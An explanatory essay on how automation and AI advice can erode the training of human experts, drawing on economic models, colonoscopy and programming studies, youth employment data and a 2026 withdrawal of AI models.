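A factory that uses software to inspect its welds still needs somebody who can tell when the software is wrong, and that person usually learned by doing the work the software now does. Suppose trainees at a company that makes pressure pipes spend their first years reading routine X-rays of welds, while senior inspectors correct them and explain the unusual ones. The company then buys a program that reads routine X-rays faster and more accurately than a trainee. The senior inspectors keep the doubtful cases, output rises, and the company stops hiring trainees because it has nothing for them to do. This works well for fifteen years. Then the last senior inspector retires and the steel supplier changes its alloy. The program starts to pass cracked welds, and nobody left at the company has read enough X-rays to notice.

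Deskilling is the loss of a person's or profession's ability because a machine now does the work. The four inspectors in this example kept their skill until they retired, but nobody learned it from them. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses its title to describe novices who never become good at the job. An expert can regain lost skill by practising, but a novice needs a teacher, and by then there may be none. American weapons laboratories had a similar problem when they paused testing in 1958 and younger staff came to trust calculations that nobody could check.

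### Fewer trainees for the best experts

Enrique Ide's *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models how this could affect a whole economy. In the model, people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. An expert's project consists of many routine tasks, each done by a novice or a machine. Machines do the work better but can do only some of the tasks, so every working expert hires novices for the rest. A novice who works beside an expert becomes exactly as skilled as that expert.

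Novices therefore compete to work for the best experts and accept low pay to do so. They have no savings, and no bank will lend against a skill they have yet to learn, so the most they can offer is to work for nothing. The weakest experts find it unprofitable to hire anyone and drop out. The best pass their skill on to several people each, and the average level rises from one generation to the next. Over the long run, output is multiplied each period by

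*s*^θ

where *s* is the number of novices per expert and θ (theta) is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when exceptionally skilled experts are more common.

When machines take over more of the tasks, each project produces more, because machines outperform novices. The best experts need fewer novices, and the novices they no longer hire go to work for weaker experts, who can now run projects too. Output jumps, and every novice still has a job. But some novices learn from worse teachers than they would have had, and they become worse teachers themselves.

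In Ide's numerical illustration, automation cuts the number of novices per expert from 1.7 to 1.2, machines are twice as productive as novices, and θ is 0.5. Growth falls from about 30 per cent a period to about 10 per cent. The table gives the resulting output, where 100 is the level without automation at the time the machines arrive.

| Periods after the machines arrive | Output without them | Output with them |
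|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 168 |
| 1 | 130 | 184 |
| 2 | 170 | 202 |
| 3 | 222 | 221 |
| 4 | 289 | 242 |

If a period lasts ten years, the automated economy is ahead for almost thirty years. Its output never falls, so nobody looking only at its own figures would see anything wrong. The experts who cut trainee places have no reason to worry about this, because they benefit from the machines while much of the harm falls on novices who could not pay for the places they lost.

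The result depends most on the assumption that an expert can supervise only one project. If machines need less supervision than novices, an expert might run several projects and take on more novices in total, and automation would then spread skill faster. Ide considers this case but thinks the early evidence on AI fits the gloomier one better. In an extension of the model, automating tasks that teach nothing does no harm. The pipe company could safely automate its inspection forms, but trainees learn from reading the X-rays.

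Ide's model measures skill on a single scale, so the best practice spreads more slowly but never disappears. In a real programme, one person may be the only one with a particular skill. Growth in the model requires more than one novice per expert, and a company with a single specialist and no trainee is already below that level.

### General knowledge that nobody is paid to add

A second model deals with knowledge that a whole community shares. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, assume that a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as this patient's symptoms. Knowledge of the case is useless without general knowledge. People gain both through the same effort, but they are rewarded only for the case at hand. For example, a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug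 benefits mainly because her own system works again. If she publishes an explanation, other engineers gain far more from it than she does.

In this model, AI gives good advice about particular cases, so people have less reason to work things out for themselves and add less to general knowledge. That knowledge also loses value over time because the world changes. As it shrinks, people gain even less from working things out, and the next generation makes even less effort to do so.

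Whether this ends in collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls, which economists call the elasticity of effort. A 10 per cent fall in the reward cuts effort by 10 per cent if the elasticity is 1, and by 47 per cent if it is 6.

The model behaves differently above and below an elasticity of 4. When general knowledge is scarce, the effort needed to maintain the stock is proportional to its square, while the effort people make is proportional to the stock raised to half the elasticity. If the stock halves, the effort needed falls to a quarter. At an elasticity of 2, the effort people make only halves, so the stock recovers. At 6, it falls to an eighth, and the stock shrinks towards zero. Above 4, AI advice that passes a certain accuracy makes general knowledge collapse whatever its starting level. Below 4, general knowledge still declines as the advice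 improves, and beyond some level of accuracy people end up worse off.

Acemoglu and colleagues' crucial assumption is that only people produce general knowledge. In an extension of their model, AI adds some too, so the stock of general knowledge never reaches zero, although more accurate AI advice still lowers it. They accept that AI can make discoveries where a computer can check the answer, and it now does so in mathematics. Their original assumption is more plausible for a physical material such as Fogbank.

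*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the collapse depends, and that earlier technologies prompted similar alarms. It cites a 25 per cent fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The fall supports the argument's first step, that people contribute less, but does not show that programmers know less. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, points out that the generations in the model do not overlap, so it has no older people to go on teaching.

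Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could make AI advice less accurate, which *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls politically infeasible. Their other remedy, better sharing of what people learn, always helps in the model and has fewer opponents. A company could try a mild version of the first remedy by hiding the AI's answer until a trainee has written down her own.

### Doctors who went back to working without AI

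Medicine provides the most direct evidence of deskilling. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can now mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, comparing colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points, with a likely range of 1.6 to 10.5.

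*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. It noted that the Polish study was not randomised and covered only a few months in one country, so the season or a change in the patients might explain the fall. If doctors used the AI mainly on patients more likely to have adenomas, for example, the rate among the others would drop without any loss of skill.

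*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The trial counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

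| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors hardly changed. The inexperienced ones found more while they had the AI, but once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between patients, these doctors were no better or worse afterwards than at the start.

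The Norwegian design is stronger because the same doctors stopped using the AI. Its figures for experienced doctors are consistent with a fall of up to 24 per cent in the odds of finding a polyp, whereas the Polish estimate was a fall of 31 per cent. But the Norwegian study had only six experienced doctors, and three of the inexperienced ones did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase. Neither study followed doctors long enough to show the effects of ten years with AI, or included any who had never worked without it. For now, the claim that a few months of AI harm an expert's skill is doubtful.

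### Learning to program with an assistant

The evidence about novices is more worrying. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who regularly used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Half of them had an AI assistant. Each engineer built two features with Trio and then took a quiz.

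Engineers with the AI assistant scored about 4 points lower on a 27-point scale than those without it. They finished in a median of about 19.5 minutes, compared with 23 for the others, but that difference could be due to chance. The score gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a programmer needs most when checking code that a machine wrote. The two groups' scores overlapped a good deal. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen engineer with AI would have outscored one without it about three times in ten.

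Both researchers worked at Anthropic, which sells AI for programming, so they had no commercial reason to find harm. But the experiment lasted one session and the quiz came straight afterwards, so engineers might still learn Trio well over several months of using it with AI. Anthropic also reports that people who asked the assistant for explanations, or asked it conceptual questions while writing their own code, showed a better grasp of the material. The researchers did not assign anyone to work that way, so these people may have been keener to learn.

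### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

How well AI could teach juniors matters little if employers hire fewer of them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to compare occupations by how much of their work AI can do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. They put the gap at 19 per cent, up from 16 per cent a year earlier. The gap was concentrated in jobs where AI replaces tasks instead of helping people do them. They found no widespread loss of jobs across the economy.

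Other economists doubt that AI is the cause, and Iscenko and Millet (2026) call that diagnosis flawed. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, and employers who expect a downturn often stop hiring beginners first. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, says other researchers found similar effects in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was not released until late November that year, so it cannot have caused any fall that began earlier. Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again* asks why AI would replace only the young, and why pay growth in exposed jobs has not slowed.

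Ide's model could explain why age matters, since juniors carry out routine tasks while seniors supply judgement. Interest rates are also a poor explanation for a gap that was still widening in mid-2026. AI is therefore probably part of the cause, but payroll data cannot separate its effect cleanly from other changes in these occupations. The data also do not show who trains the young people who are hired, which matters most in Ide's model.

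The effect on expertise will take years to appear. RAND estimated that it takes 10 to 15 years to develop someone who can lead a submarine design, so if fewer engineers are hired in 2026, fewer people will be able to lead designs from about 2036. Payroll records suggest that this drop in hiring may be happening in office work such as software and customer service. They provide little evidence about shipyards or reactor sites, where retirement and gaps between orders are still the more obvious threats.

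### When the model is withdrawn

A company that no longer has its own experts depends on its AI supplier. On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to get approval before foreign nationals could use them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). Officials believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Anthropic's reply that a narrow flaw should not be "cause for recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

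On 26 June the government gave a small group of approved organisations access to Mythos 5, Stratfor reports. Both models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Customers could not have known on 12 June that the interruption would last 19 days. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) argues that the interruption gave foreign customers a reason not to build their future on American AI.

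If the pipe company had been reading its X-rays with Fable 5, it would still have the X-rays, its instructions to the model, and a log of past answers, but not the model's weights (the billions of numbers that make up the model), which stay with the supplier. It could send the X-rays to another supplier's model, probably within days, and that would be enough for most office work.

The new weld-inspection model needs testing before anyone relies on it, as the new fibre in NASA's PICA heat shields did. The company could test the model on old X-rays of welds that it later cut open. If it had kept no such cases, it would need an inspector to decide which model was right when the old and new ones disagreed. Less dramatic changes carry the same risk, because suppliers retire old models and update current ones, and a customer who doesn't repeat the tests may not notice that the answers have changed.

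A retiring expert's knowledge is lost to one employer, which can still phone her, as Raytheon did with its retired engineers when it needed to build Stingers again. But if a supplier withdraws a model, all its customers lose it on the same day, and those who need human experts start looking for the same few people.

### Reasons not to worry, and how to test them

AI might itself train the next generation. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI scored better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than doctors who trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result. Pedersen's inexperienced doctors, by contrast, kept no measurable benefit. A stronger test would randomly assign apprentices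 to train with or without an AI tutor for a year or more, then test both groups without AI on examples that included mistakes a machine had made.

Models are also improving quickly, and a better model may need less checking. This argument is stronger for diagnosing locomotives than for jobs where faults take decades to appear. To justify less checking, a company would need to show that the model alone makes fewer serious mistakes than the model with expert review, including on unusual cases such as a new alloy. Having a second model review the work would help only if the two tend to make different mistakes. Better models could also worsen the loss of human skill, because people have less reason to learn as the advice improves, which is the mechanism Acemoglu and colleagues describe.

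A company that fears losing its supplier can keep a copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and nobody can switch off remotely. It may be less capable than the best commercial models, but a model that was good enough to read weld X-rays last year will be equally good next year if the welds stay the same. The weights are useless without working computers and software to run them, a problem that the IMAGE satellite's team also had. Staff would need to test the copy every year by starting it on a machine with no internet connection and checking its answers against a saved set. They would still need somebody who could judge its answers to new questions.

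Some skills are not worth keeping. Few people would pay to revive the tube welding used in the F-1 engine, for example. The same may be true of reading routine X-rays, if a company can wait while it hires or trains someone. A manager can test this by switching off the software that reads them for a week, with the former inspectors on hand, and recording what the staff cannot do.

The harder case is a company that is willing to lose the skill of doing the work but wants to keep the skill of checking it. Shen and Tamkin's result on debugging suggests that people learn to check partly by doing, but one quiz is not enough to establish this. A factory could test it by planting known faults among the X-rays and comparing inspectors who learned by reading films themselves with newcomers who have only reviewed the program's answers. If the newcomers catch as many faults, the factory can drop the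 old training. If they miss more, it should keep having trainees read some films unaided, even though the program would read them faster.
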